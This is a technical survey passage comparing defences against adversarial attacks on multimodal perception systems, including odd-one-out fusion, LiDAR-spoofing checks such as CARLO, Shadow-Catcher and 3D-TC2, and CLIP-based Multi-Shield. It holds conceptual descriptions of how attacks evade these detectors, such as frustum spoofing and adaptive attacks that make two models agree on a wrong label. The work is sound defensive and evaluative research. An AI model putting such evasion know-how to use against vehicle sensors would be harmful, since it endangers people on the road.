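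### Results against an attacker who knows the defence

The attacks in the main experiments were adaptive, meaning that the attacker knew every parameter of the defended model, including the odd-one-out network, and followed the gradient of the final error through the whole model. Yang and colleagues compared their model with a gating baseline, which multiplies each modality's features by a learned weight and was also trained on attacked inputs. They also report results for an "oracle", a model built without the attacked modality, as if it were known in advance which one to ignore. The table gives, in per cent, verb accuracy for EPIC-Kitchens, average precision for cars of medium difficulty for KITTI (a score that penalises both missed cars and false boxes), and the accuracy of the positive-or-negative decision for MOSI.

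| Task | Attacked modality | Ordinary fusion | Gating | Odd-one-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | Frames | 0.1 | 26.0 | 48.0 | 55.8 |
| | Motion | 0.2 | 35.9 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| | Sound | 0.1 | 21.3 | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| KITTI | Camera | 14.3 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| | LiDAR depth | 1.6 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| | Stereo depth | 3.6 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| MOSI | Sound | 56.9 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
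| | Video | 51.2 | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| | Text | 39.5 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

The odd-one-out model beat the gating baseline in every row and came within eight points of the oracle. On clean data, verb accuracy rose from 59.0% to 61.5% and MOSI accuracy from 79.8% to 82.0%. Precision for cars fell from 93.5% to 90.6%, a difference that Yang and colleagues found to be within the variation between validation sets.

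They also replaced the odd-one-out network with a random one to see how much of the gain came from identifying the attacked modality. On EPIC-Kitchens, accuracy under attack returned to 0.0%, and for cars it was 17.9% at best. On MOSI, the random version reached 74.5% when the sound was attacked, slightly more than the real network. Training the fusion networks on attacked inputs therefore explains much of the result on MOSI, but hardly any of it on the other two tasks.

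The attacks were moderate. They ran for ten steps, and their objective was to make the final answer wrong. It had no separate term for making the odd-one-out network classify all inputs as clean, although gradients did flow through that network. Yang and colleagues also trained the defence on the kind of attack they then tested it against. They report good results against other kinds too, but the defended model's clean accuracy differs slightly between some of these tests (61.5%, 60.2% and 60.8%), which suggests that they trained a new model for each. The only attack that was clearly unfamiliar to the defended model was transferred from single-modality models, and it was not designed to get past the defence.

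### Reading the detection rates

The odd-one-out network is also a detector. Yang and colleagues report how often it picks the correct output from four, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

| Task | Clean inputs | First modality attacked | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | 66.8% | Frames 73.4% | Motion 88.6% | Sound 84.7% |
| KITTI | 96.2% | Camera 93.5% | LiDAR depth 98.2% | Stereo depth 98.0% |
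| MOSI | 94.8% | Sound 95.3% | Video 91.2% | Text 86.4% |

On EPIC-Kitchens the network recognises only 66.8% of clean clips as clean, so it wrongly flags a modality in about a third of them. It would be useless as an alarm that made the system refuse to answer. Inside the fusion model, these false alarms do little harm to clean accuracy because the model still answers from the remaining modalities. An ordinary model with two modalities classifies 50.0% to 55.8% of verbs correctly, against 59.0% for one with all three. The false positive rate on KITTI is far lower, at 3.8%, but if one input in 10,000 were attacked, there would still be about 380 false alarms for every attack.

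Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to redundancy. On KITTI, ordinary models that use only the camera, only LiDAR depth or only stereo depth score 92.9%, 87.0% and 88.3% for cars, and a model that uses all three scores 93.5%. Each modality holds almost everything the task needs, so a false reading from one clearly conflicts with the other two. On EPIC-Kitchens, the best single-modality model identifies the full action (verb and noun) in 19.0% of clips, and a model that uses all three modalities does so in 30.2%. Much of the information there exists in only one modality. The sound of running water fits many pictures of a kitchen, and a network trained on such loosely matched inputs can't easily distinguish a manipulated clip from an unusual one. The results for the two datasets aren't fully comparable, because the perturbation budget for pictures on KITTI was twice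 that on EPIC-Kitchens, and larger changes are probably easier to detect.

It is also unclear whether the network really compares modalities. It was trained on thousands of attacked feature vectors, and it could have learned to recognize them individually, without comparing them with the other modalities. Two results suggest this. On MOSI, sound alone predicts the speaker's opinion in only 59.3% of cases, where guessing gives 50%, yet the network identifies attacks on the sound 95.3% of the time. The network also did worse when Yang and colleagues gave it only representations that are easy to compare, such as the differences between the outputs of single-modality models. Its recognition of attacks on motion fell from 88.6% to 41.3%. They suggest that the full features contain useful context, but these may equally contain traces of the attack. The result for sound could also have another explanation,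 which is that the sound and the video share information unrelated to the speaker's opinion. The paper does not include a detector restricted to one modality at a time, which would help to settle the question.

### Why two modalities are not enough

A disagreement between two modalities doesn't show which one is wrong. If the camera shows a car and LiDAR shows an empty road, the error could be in either. A third modality makes it possible to tell. Suppose the attacker has changed modality 1. Then 1 disagrees with both 2 and 3, while 2 and 3 agree with each other, so the modality involved in both disagreements must be the one the attacker changed.

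This inference works only if the attacker has changed a single modality. If an attacker changes modalities 1 and 2 independently, all three disagree, and the pattern no longer shows which ones were attacked. If the attacker changes 1 and 2 so that they support the same false answer, modality 3 is the one that disagrees, and a defence that compares modalities would discard the only correct input. Yang and colleagues' network also has no output for "two modalities attacked". Covering every combination of three modalities would take eight outputs instead of four, and the number doubles with each further modality. They leave attacks on several modalities to future work, which they say would require scaling up the method.

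They assume a single-source attack because independent sensors seldom fail together, but in two of their tasks one input is computed from another. KITTI's stereo depth map comes from the camera images, and EPIC-Kitchens' optical flow comes from the video frames. The experiments changed one of these inputs and left the other alone, which is possible for an attacker who can write to the computer's memory after the depth map or optical flow is computed. An attacker who painted an object or interfered with the camera could change both inputs at once, and the attacked modalities would then outnumber the clean one.

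Only sensors that hold information about the disputed fact can therefore help identify the false modality. In the frustum attack described earlier, false LiDAR points put a car at the wrong distance. A stereo depth map could contradict them, but the single camera image fits either distance. Only two of the three modalities measure the distance, so the tie between LiDAR and stereo remains.

### Several attacked modalities, and missing ones

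Later defences against multi-source attacks mostly don't try to identify which modality was attacked. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacks all modalities at once and gives more of the perturbation budget to those that are easiest to exploit. It estimates how exploitable a modality is by multiplying the size of its features by the size of the loss gradient with respect to them. On CMU-MOSEI, a larger collection of opinion videos, the attack reduced an undefended model's accuracy from 77.9% to 0% at the larger of two budgets. The paper's defence, VARMAT, adds a penalty on large gradients to adversarial training, and kept accuracy at about 65%. On AVMNIST, which has only images and sound, the best version reached only 8.5%. The perturbations changed the extracted features directly, so it is unclear what change to a real video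 would produce them. *MMCert* (2024), described in a later section, uses certification to cover attacks on every modality at once.

The closest successor to the odd-one-out model is probably RDML, from Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*. It too tries to reduce the influence of attacked inputs, which they call views, but it does not assume that there is at most one. For each view, a network that has trained on attacked examples outputs an amount of evidence $e_k\ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. With $S=\sum_k (e_k+1)$, the belief in class $k$ and the uncertainty of the view are

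$$b_k=\frac{e_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}.$$

If there are two classes, with evidence of 8 for the first and 0 for the second, the belief in the first class is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2. If a view has no evidence for any class, its uncertainty is 1, and combining it with the other views doesn't change their result. Before this step, RDML splits each view's features into a part that appears clean and a part that appears attacked. It tries to repair the second part and gives less weight to what it cannot repair.

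With one random view attacked, RDML correctly classified 89.0% of the face images in the PIE dataset, compared with 73.7% for the next best method. On MSRC, which has five views, RDML's accuracy fell and its uncertainty rose as more views were attacked, but it remained more accurate than the other methods. Uncertainty alone is not a reliable warning, though, because ECML, an older method of the same family, became less uncertain under attack while its accuracy fell sharply.

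Two features of the experiments weaken this evidence. Most of the views are numerical descriptions of the same photograph, such as its brightness and texture, so altering the photograph would change all of them. Also, on PIE, RDML's accuracy rose from 89.0% to 94.3% when the perturbation budget increased from 8/255 to 0.1. A larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does, so a competent attacker can't do worse with it. The rise more likely means that the attack failed to find perturbations that exist, though Wang, Duan and colleagues treat it as a sign of robustness. The test set has only 136 images, so chance may also play a part.

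A missing modality is easier to handle than a manipulated one, because its absence is usually known. *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise* (2025) describes two common approaches: reconstructing the missing modality from the others, and giving the model a label that marks it as missing. The odd-one-out model could handle this case with little change. Each network $e_i$ already works without modality $i$, so if a sensor were known to have failed, the system could set the corresponding weight to 1.

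Contradictory inputs don't come with such a label, even when nobody has attacked them. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) gave ten general-purpose models a video, a sound and a text that all showed the same thing, such as a barking dog, and then replaced one or more with material about something else. Human annotators marked as correct the answer that the most modalities supported, or abstaining if there was a tie or no clear evidence. Replacing one modality lowered accuracy by only 9 points on average, far less than the attacks on EPIC-Kitchens did, probably because ordinary material is not optimised to push the model's scores towards a wrong answer. Replacing the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points and replacing the video by 6.1, while replacing the sound made almost no difference. When all three were replaced, the annotators judged that abstaining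 was right in about 98% of cases, but two of the models, VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4, abstained less than 20% of the time when asked for a direct answer.

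## Checking a vehicle's sensors against each other, over time and against physics

A camera and a LiDAR on the same vehicle should agree on an object's position, size, class and motion. Only the LiDAR measures distance, so the camera can confirm an object's direction and apparent size but not its true position. The camera gives evidence of the object's class through colour and texture, and the LiDAR through shape. The systems described here estimate motion by comparing successive frames.

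Most research on these checks concerns LiDAR spoofing, the injection of false laser points described earlier. The attacker usually wants to create a ghost, an object that isn't there, so that the vehicle brakes hard in traffic. The vehicle may be able to detect the ghost because the camera doesn't show it, because it was absent from the preceding frames, or because the laser beam passes through it where a real car would block the beam.

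### Camera against LiDAR

A basic check pairs the two sensors' boxes as late fusion does, but also requires their labels to match, and raises an alarm for any unmatched box. LIFE, a defence Liu and Park published in 2021, adds two comparisons, according to Hallyburton and colleagues. It uses a stereo pair of cameras to locate distinctive features in three dimensions and checks for LiDAR points in the same places. It also uses trained models to predict what a sensor should record and compares the prediction with the actual data.

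Fusion alone stops most ghost objects that the camera image contradicts. In tests by Hallyburton and colleagues, these naive attacks generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three fusion models, but a fourth, EPNET, remained vulnerable. Nearly 40% of EPNET's detections on clean KITTI scenes were false, so it apparently reports objects on weak evidence.

The frustum attack described earlier gets past this protection. In almost every model tested, at least one attack produced a ghost for nearly every target car between 15 and 60 metres away. At 35 metres, an attack could also make the real car disappear from the output in about half of cases for every model except EPNET. These figures are for an attacker who tries many settings and keeps the best, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

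Hallyburton and colleagues argue from LIFE's design, without running it, that it would fail to notice a car at the wrong range, even though its stereo cameras can measure distance. Its stereo comparison starts from features in the images and looks for matching LiDAR points, not the reverse, so it can overlook an extra cluster of LiDAR points. Liu and Park themselves list ghosts behind or very near a real object as a common failure. Some spoofed objects stay consistent across both sensors, whether the attacker tampers with the LiDAR alone, as in the frustum attack, or deceives both, as *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes.

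Harmless disagreement between sensors causes the opposite error, a false alarm, if the matching rule is strict. At night a camera may miss a car that the LiDAR detects, and a parked van may hide a cyclist from one sensor but not the other because the sensors sit in different places on the vehicle.

### Occlusion: CARLO

The next check needs only the LiDAR. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) found that object detectors accept a sparse cluster of points as a nearby car. Real cars do return few points when they are distant or mostly hidden, but the detectors don't check for either condition. In the KITTI dataset, a real car 5 to 10 metres away returns about 2,000 points on average, while the strongest spoofing attack then known could inject 200.

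Their defence, CARLO, takes the boxes from an object detector together with the original points and measures how much laser light passes through each box. Its fast test looks at all the points in the wedge of space that the box covers as seen from the sensor, and computes

$$g=\frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{all points in the wedge}} .$$

In a simplified example, suppose 2,000 pulses travel towards a box. If the car is real, nearly all hit it and $g$ is close to 0. If the car is a ghost made of 200 points, the other 1,800 pulses pass through and hit whatever is behind, so $g$ is about 0.9.

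Points from the ground and errors in the box blur the difference, so CARLO uses two thresholds. It accepts a box if $g$ is clearly low and rejects it if $g$ is clearly high. For the cases in between, it divides the box into cubes with sides of 25 centimetres, traces the laser's path, and computes

$$f=\frac{\text{cubes that the laser has shown to be empty}}{\text{all cubes in the box}} .$$

A real car blocks the sensor's view of its interior, so few of its cubes count as empty. This second test separated real cars from ghosts cleanly in the training data but takes about 100 milliseconds per car. Using it only for doubtful boxes cuts the average to 8.5 milliseconds.

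On KITTI scenes with ghosts 5 to 8 metres ahead, CARLO reduced the success rate of the strongest attacks from more than 95% to below 9.5%. Across attacks of different strengths, the average success rate with CARLO was about 5.5%. At least 99.5% of its alarms were correct, and Sun and colleagues found that all the real cars it rejected were at least 40 metres away. CARLO also made the detectors slightly more accurate on ordinary objects by removing mistakes such as a flower bed labelled as a car.

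The 99.5% figure comes from a test in which every scan contained an attack. If attacks are rare, the share of correct alarms falls, as in the earlier example of a million inputs. Assuming one ghost per scan, 99.5% is consistent with wrongly rejecting up to one real car in about 200 scans, or one every 20 seconds for a sensor that scans ten times a second.

CARLO's greater weakness is distance. Hallyburton and colleagues confirmed that it works at close range, but attacks that placed ghosts at 30 metres succeeded almost as often with CARLO as without it. Fewer laser pulses reach a distant box, so there is less evidence that any of them pass through. An attacker can also make real objects look transparent to the laser, so that CARLO treats them as fake. In simulation, such attacks on objects 50 metres away reached a success rate of more than 40%. CARLO was almost useless against frustum attacks,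 at least 99.7% of which still succeeded against the four camera-LiDAR models tested.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that CARLO offers no guarantee, unlike the certified road segmentation discussed later. They also built a detector that learns to use occlusion. It reduced the average success rate of their attacks to about 2.3%, but it requires retraining the model. Hallyburton and colleagues found that 90% of frustum attacks also got past this detector.

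### Shadows: Shadow-Catcher

Pedestrians and cyclists return far fewer LiDAR points than cars, so a ghost pedestrian can look nearly as dense as a real one. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) therefore checked the area behind the object instead. A solid object leaves a shadow there, a region without points because the laser cannot reach it. They examined 607 objects in 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found a shadow for 98.3% of them.

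Shadow-Catcher draws lines from the sensor past the edges of each detected box to mark where the shadow should lie. If the sensor is at height $H$ and the far side of an object of height $h$ is at distance $d$, the shadow has length

$$l=d\,\frac{h}{H-h} .$$

For a sensor 2 metres above the road and a car 1.5 metres high whose far side is 8 metres away, this gives 24 metres. The detector counts only points within 20 centimetres of the ground, which excludes overhanging branches and signs.

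Real shadows contain stray points too, mostly near their edges, so the position of each point matters. Let $r$ run from 0 at the object to 1 at the far end of the shadow, and $q$ from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the edge. With a parameter $\alpha$ that sets how fast the weight declines, the formulas of Hau and colleagues simplify to

$$w=2^{-(r+q)/\alpha},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{\bar w-2^{-2/\alpha}}{1-2^{-2/\alpha}},$$

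where $\bar w$ is the average weight of the points in the shadow. The score runs from 0 to 1, and Shadow-Catcher treats a shadow as suspicious above 0.2. Take $\alpha=0.5$ as an example. A single point just behind the object and near the centre line, at $r=q=0.1$, gives a score of 0.74. A single point halfway along and near the edge, at $r=0.5$ and $q=0.9$, gives 0.09.

One badly placed point can therefore make a real object look suspicious, so an attacker might be able to get a real pedestrian rejected. A second stage guards against this by grouping the points into clusters. The laser reaches the road behind a ghost and leaves many clusters there, whereas 86% of genuine shadows had none. A classifier using the number and density of clusters distinguished genuine shadows from ghosts' with about 96% accuracy. In the paper's analysis, an attacker limited to 200 points could not make a typical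 genuine shadow look like a ghost's.

Hau and colleagues tested the first stage on 600 KITTI scenes with ghost cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 metres ahead. It detected 94% of the ghosts, with a false positive rate of 6.9%. The scenes they had examined by hand contained about five objects each, so 6.9% per object would mean a false alarm in about one scan in three, before the second stage corrects some of these errors. The first stage typically missed ghosts where the road behind them had returned no points anyway. False alarms came from larger objects standing behind smaller ones.

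The method's range is also limited, because beyond about 10 metres the LiDAR returns so few points that an attacker could imitate both an object and its shadow.

Hallyburton and colleagues got weaker results when they rebuilt Shadow-Catcher. They point out that the original evaluation used parameters tuned on the test data and boxes from human labels, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have. An object detector's boxes are less exact, so the predicted shadow is slightly misplaced and includes points that don't belong to it. In their tests of frustum attacks on the four camera-LiDAR models, 58% to 91% of the attacks still succeeded, and the check rejected 64% to 97% of real objects.

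Shadows can also reveal the opposite kind of attack, which hides a real object from the detector. The hidden object still blocks the laser, so its shadow remains. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, search for these empty regions first and then locate whatever casts them.

### Earlier frames: 3D-TC2

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher examine one scan at a time. You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, used the fact that a real car does not usually appear from nowhere. Their method, 3D-TC2, works as follows:

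1. An object detector draws boxes in the current scan.
2. A second network, MotionNet, receives only the preceding scans, 20 by default. It divides the ground into a grid and predicts for every cell whether it will now contain a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bike, something else or background.
3. The system lays the boxes over the grid and finds the most common label among the cells in each box.
4. If that label differs from the detector's, the system flags the object.

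A ghost that appears in a single scan has no history, so most of its cells should count as background. You et al. tested this on a small version of nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, by inserting a ghost about 8 metres ahead in each of 362 key frames. They repeated the test with three object types and two object detectors, PointPillars and SECOND.

| Ghost | Fooled PointPillars | Of these, flagged | Fooled SECOND | Of these, flagged |
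|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 353 | 98.6% | 349 | 98.3% |
| Pedestrian | 325 | 56.9% | 158 | 47.5% |
| Cyclist | 341 | 95.0% | 343 | 45.8% |

Only the result for cars is good. The 95.0% for cyclists is misleading because MotionNet rarely recognises real cyclists, so a check based on its predictions would tend to flag them too. In clean scenes, it gave the right label to 1.2% of the cells in the boxes that PointPillars drew around nearby cyclists, compared with 84.5% for vehicles.

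You and colleagues also report a "recall" of about 92% for cars, which they say covers both spoofed and genuine objects. The check missed fewer than 2% of the ghost cars, so the 92% figure may mean that it wrongly flagged a noticeable share of real ones, but they don't give a false positive rate. A real car that emerges from behind a lorry also has little history, so the check could plausibly flag it.

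They conclude that 3D-TC2, at 98%, performs better than CARLO at 94.5% and Shadow-Catcher at 94%, but the three figures measure different things.

| | CARLO | Shadow-Catcher | 3D-TC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | KITTI | KITTI | nuScenes, small version |
| Ghosts | Cars | Cars, pedestrians, cyclists | Cars |
| Source of the boxes | Object detectors | Human labels | Object detectors |
| What the figure counts | Apparently all attacks minus the 5.5% that succeeded | Ghosts flagged | Ghosts flagged, out of those that fooled the object detector |
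| Figure | 94.5% | 94% | 98% |

CARLO's figure includes attacks that would have failed without any defence. Sun and colleagues put the average success rate against undefended models at about 80%. If CARLO cut that to 5.5%, it stopped about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That 93% is more comparable to 3D-TC2's 98%, but the recordings and the mix of attack strengths differ, so these figures aren't enough to rank the two defences.

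In their tests of 3D-TC2, You and colleagues used only ghosts that last for one scan. They left longer-lasting ghosts, which build up a history of detections, to future work. A simulation by Hallyburton and colleagues suggests that such ghosts could be a problem, although it used an ordinary tracking algorithm rather than 3D-TC2. They simulated a ghost over ten successive frames, and the tracker accepted eight of the false detections as a car on a collision course. An object that stays hidden from the start presents the same difficulty, because it is missing from both the predictions and the detections, so the two match.

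Later research extends the idea of checking sensor data over time. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) cites ADoPT, a 2023 detector that applies the idea to individual LiDAR points. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites *That person moves like a car*, a 2023 paper on detecting attacks that change an object's class.

### Two tasks on one camera image

Some facts, such as the text on a sign, reach a vehicle only through its camera. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit of the chip company Qualcomm, therefore compares the results of two tasks on the same image rather than two modalities. One task draws boxes around objects, and the other, instance segmentation, outlines them.

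A box and an outline match if they overlap by more than a set IoU, for example 50%, and have the same label. Let $M$ be the number of matches, and $N_{\text{det}}$ and $N_{\text{seg}}$ the numbers of objects that the two models report. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of $M/N_{\text{det}}$ and $M/N_{\text{seg}}$, which simplifies to

$$C=\frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}}+N_{\text{seg}}} .$$

With 10 boxes, 8 outlines and 6 matches, $C$ is 0.67. The detector flags an image if its score falls below a threshold.

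Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 street scenes with 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255. They paired each of six box-drawing models with each of five segmentation models. All 30 pairs had an AUC above 0.85, most were above 0.95, and the best reached 0.999.

Pairs of models with similar architectures worked best. An attack on one model carried over to the other but caused different errors. Both models detected objects that did not exist, but these objects differed in number, size and label. Similar models also agreed more closely on clean images, so their disagreement under attack stood out more.

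The researchers then designed an adaptive attack that tried to fool both models and make their outputs agree. For one pair, the average score was 0.91 on clean images, 0.34 when the attack aimed only to fool both models, and 0.52 when it also aimed for agreement. The detector's AUC was still 0.95 when the attack weighted agreement most heavily. Chen and colleagues add that the attack's objective could be improved, so a better attack may lower the AUC further.

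These attacks filled the output with errors, which made them easier to detect with a score for the whole image. A more selective attack could be much harder to detect. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and an attack removes one car, perhaps the one directly ahead, from the first model's output. The score would be $18/19$, or 0.95, which is above the clean average of 0.91 for the pair just described. Chen and colleagues didn't test this case, and checking each object separately would probably detect it better.

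### Physical tests and the response to an alarm

The LiDAR detection rates above all come from recordings into which researchers digitally inserted ghosts, but Chen and colleagues ran a small physical test of their camera check. They printed a stop sign with a perturbation aimed at the box-drawing model and drove towards it from 50 metres away. The sign fooled that model at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still recognised it, and the detector registered the attack in real time. The test was a single demonstration with one sign and a perturbation that targeted only one of the two models, and it gives no detection rate or false positive rate.

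Research on physical LiDAR attacks and defences is growing. *MirrorGuard* (2026) presents a software defence that removes the false points a real mirror creates in a vehicle's LiDAR data. Its developers believe it is the first defence of its kind. *From lab to road* covers both carrying out and detecting LiDAR spoofing at high speed and over long distances.

In the stop-sign test, the alarm went only to a log and did not affect the driving. It is hard to decide how a vehicle should respond to an alarm, because a ghost is meant to make it brake. If the vehicle brakes whenever its checks disagree, the attacker succeeds even when the detector works, but if it ignores every flagged object, a false alarm could lead it to hit a real one. Sun and colleagues consider emergency braking the safer choice when a ghost is indistinguishable from a real car, and You and colleagues recommend prioritising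 collision avoidance. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) criticises defences of this kind for assuming that they will work in most cases, and examines whether a vehicle's safety controllers can keep it safe when the defences fail.

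## Checking an image against text with CLIP

An image classifier usually receives only a photograph, with no soundtrack or LiDAR scan to compare it with. The defender can instead compare the photograph with text by turning each class name into a caption, such as "Picture of a parrot", and using CLIP to measure how well the photograph fits each caption. If the classifier outputs "dog" but the photograph fits the parrot caption best, an attacker may have altered the photograph.

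CLIP's image encoder turns the photograph $x$ into a vector $h_{\text{img}}(x)$, and its text encoder turns the caption $P_i$ for class $i$ into a vector $h_{\text{txt}}(P_i)$. The fit is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$h(x,P_i)=\frac{h_{\text{img}}(x)\cdot h_{\text{txt}}(P_i)}{\lVert h_{\text{img}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{txt}}(P_i)\rVert}.$$

CLIP takes the class with the highest score as its own label for the photograph. It can do this without training on labelled examples of those classes.

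Text is a weaker second source than a LiDAR scan because the captions are the same for every photograph and carry no information about the particular scene. The classifier and CLIP both get that information from the photograph, so a perturbation reaches both sides of the comparison, as it does when two models process the same camera image.

### Redrawing the image from its label

Argos, an earlier detector, compares an image with its label without using a text encoder. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (Kiani, Awan and colleagues, 2021), which introduced it, argued that a successful adversarial example contains both visible content that fits the correct label and a perturbation that fits the wrong one. Argos redraws parts of the image to match the classifier's label and measures how much the result differs from the original.

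For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a generative model takes the top 8 rows and the classifier's label, and draws the next 8 rows pixel by pixel. It repeats this from the top 16 rows and from the top 24. A fourth picture combines the three redrawn strips. In one example, an attack made the classifier label a "go straight" road sign as "go straight or turn right", and a redrawn version looked like a mixture of the two signs. Clean signs with correct labels changed little when redrawn.

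Argos measures how much the classifier's features and output probabilities differ between the original and the redrawn pictures. It also estimates how probable the pixels are and how probable the classifier's features are for the given label, two measures taken from older detectors. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected an average of 80.7% of the attacks that had fooled the classifier, compared with 67.4% and 37.7% for two earlier detectors.

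Kiani and colleagues also designed an attack to evade Argos. The detector caught 71% of these attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 45% on a 16-class subset of the larger ImageNet collection. Both figures probably overstate Argos's robustness, because the attack tried to keep the two older measures normal but did not target the redrawn pictures. Kiani and colleagues reasoned that the attacker has no direct access to these pictures, but their threat model gives the attacker all the detector's weights, which would be enough to generate similar pictures and optimise against them.

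### Comparing two labels: Multi-Shield

Argos needs a generative model trained on each dataset, whereas CLIP can often be used as it is. The detector that Villani and colleagues built around CLIP, called Multi-Shield, works as follows:

1. The classifier $f$ gives the photograph a label, $j=f(x)$.
2. CLIP scores the photograph against a caption for each of the $K$ classes.
3. Multi-Shield subtracts CLIP's score for the classifier's label from CLIP's highest score:

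$$R(x)=\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,K\}} h(x,P_i)-h(x,P_j).$$

4. If this rejection score is zero, the two labels agree and the system outputs the label. If it is positive, the system abstains.

In an invented example, a photograph of a parrot scores 0.29 for "parrot" and 0.22 for "dog". If the classifier's label is also "parrot", $R$ is 0 and the system answers. If an attack changes the classifier's label to "dog", $R$ is 0.07 and the system abstains.

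The method would also abstain if $R$ were 0.0001, because only agreement matters. A defender who wants fewer false alarms therefore has no threshold to adjust. The method also depends on meaningful class names. CLIP cannot match a photograph to a caption such as "Picture of a Class 2", as Villani and colleagues acknowledge.

The Multi-Shield paper reports tests on thirteen classifiers and six datasets, using AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The table shows results for seven of the 22 combinations of classifier and dataset, as percentages. C1 and the last three classifiers had no adversarial training. As before, refusing an attacked image counts as a success and refusing a clean one counts as an error. The figures in brackets are the percentages of attacked images that the system refused.

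| Dataset and classifier | Clean accuracy, alone | Clean accuracy, with Multi-Shield | Robust accuracy, alone | With Multi-Shield, standard attack | With Multi-Shield, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, C1 | 94.8 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 91.8 (91.8) | 20.4 (0.4) |
| CIFAR-10, C6 | 93.7 | 91.6 | 65.6 | 88.4 (23.4) | 66.9 (0.6) |
| ImageNet, I1 | 70.9 | 63.8 | 10.3 | 88.7 (78.7) | 17.4 (4.4) |
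| ImageNet, I2 | 75.1 | 67.1 | 27.0 | 89.4 (63.5) | 32.5 (2.8) |
| Food-101, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 97.7 (97.7) | 74.4 (26.2) |
| STL-10, ResNet-50 | 97.9 | 97.2 | 0.3 | 98.8 (98.5) | 61.2 (0.5) |
| STL-10, ViT-B/16 | 97.8 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 99.2 (99.2) | 17.2 (0.1) |

Every classifier had high robust accuracy under standard attacks, but much of it came from refusals. I1 scored 88.7%, although the system correctly labeled only 10.0% of the attacked images.

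Multi-Shield helped less with C6, an adversarially trained classifier. Alone, C6 mislabelled 34.4% of the attacked images, and with Multi-Shield the system still output a wrong label for 11.6%. About a third of C6's errors remained, compared with 8% of C1's. Some of these may be images that C6 and CLIP both mislabel even without an attack. Fooling an adversarially trained classifier may also require a perturbation that imitates real features of another class, which could mislead CLIP too.

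Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it fell by about 6 points according to the paper's text, but by an average of 7.7 according to the figures in its table. The drop was probably smaller on CIFAR-10 partly because Villani and colleagues used a CLIP image encoder already fine-tuned to classify that dataset, while for ImageNet they used a general one. ImageNet also has far more classes, many of them similar, so two models have more opportunities to label a clean photograph differently.

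The adaptive attack searched for a perturbation that made the classifier and CLIP agree on a wrong label. It reduced robust accuracy from 91.8% to 20.4% for C1 and from 88.7% to 17.4% for I1. For C1, the system almost never refused to answer, so on nearly 80% of the images it output a wrong label that both models supported.

For the ImageNet classifier I1, Multi-Shield raised robust accuracy under the adaptive attack by 7.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by the same amount. For the other three, it lost more accuracy on clean images than it gained against the attack. If most images are clean and the attackers know about the defence, Multi-Shield would therefore prevent few errors while refusing many images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. It may still be worth using where a wrong label does much more harm than a refusal.

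### Whether the remaining 20% is real

C1 alone classified none of the attacked images correctly, and CLIP also scored 0% when attacked alone. Together they still labeled 20.0% of images correctly. For those images, either no single perturbation could fool both models in the same way, or the attack failed to find one.

Some of the 20% could be real robustness, even though C1 and CLIP each score 0%. Those scores mean that for every image some perturbation fools C1 and some perturbation fools CLIP, but these may be different perturbations. Even one that fools both might produce different wrong labels, which would trigger a refusal. Fooling the combined system is therefore harder than fooling either model alone.

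A weak attack is the more likely explanation for most of it. The attacker has to satisfy $R(x')\le 0$, but $R$ depends on the classifier's label, which changes abruptly, so $R$ is hard to optimise by following a gradient. A simple remedy would be to run the attack once for each of the nine wrong labels in CIFAR-10, each time following the gradient that pushes both models towards that label. Villani and colleagues state the constraint but do not explain how their version of AutoAttack handled it.

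Some of the other results are also suspiciously good. On Food-101, the system with a ResNet-50 classifier correctly labelled 48.2% of images under adaptive attack, although neither model was robust alone. On STL-10, the system correctly labelled 60.7% with a ResNet-50 and 17.1% with a ViT-B/16, a type of network that CLIP often uses as its image encoder. Two models of the same type may share more weaknesses, or it may just be easier to optimise against both at once.

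Raising the budget would help decide between these explanations. With a large enough budget, an attacker could replace the photograph with a clear picture of another class, and both models would label it as that class. Robust accuracy should then fall to zero, and if it doesn't, the attack is failing. Villani and colleagues varied the budget, but apparently only for standard attacks. The 20.4% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it.

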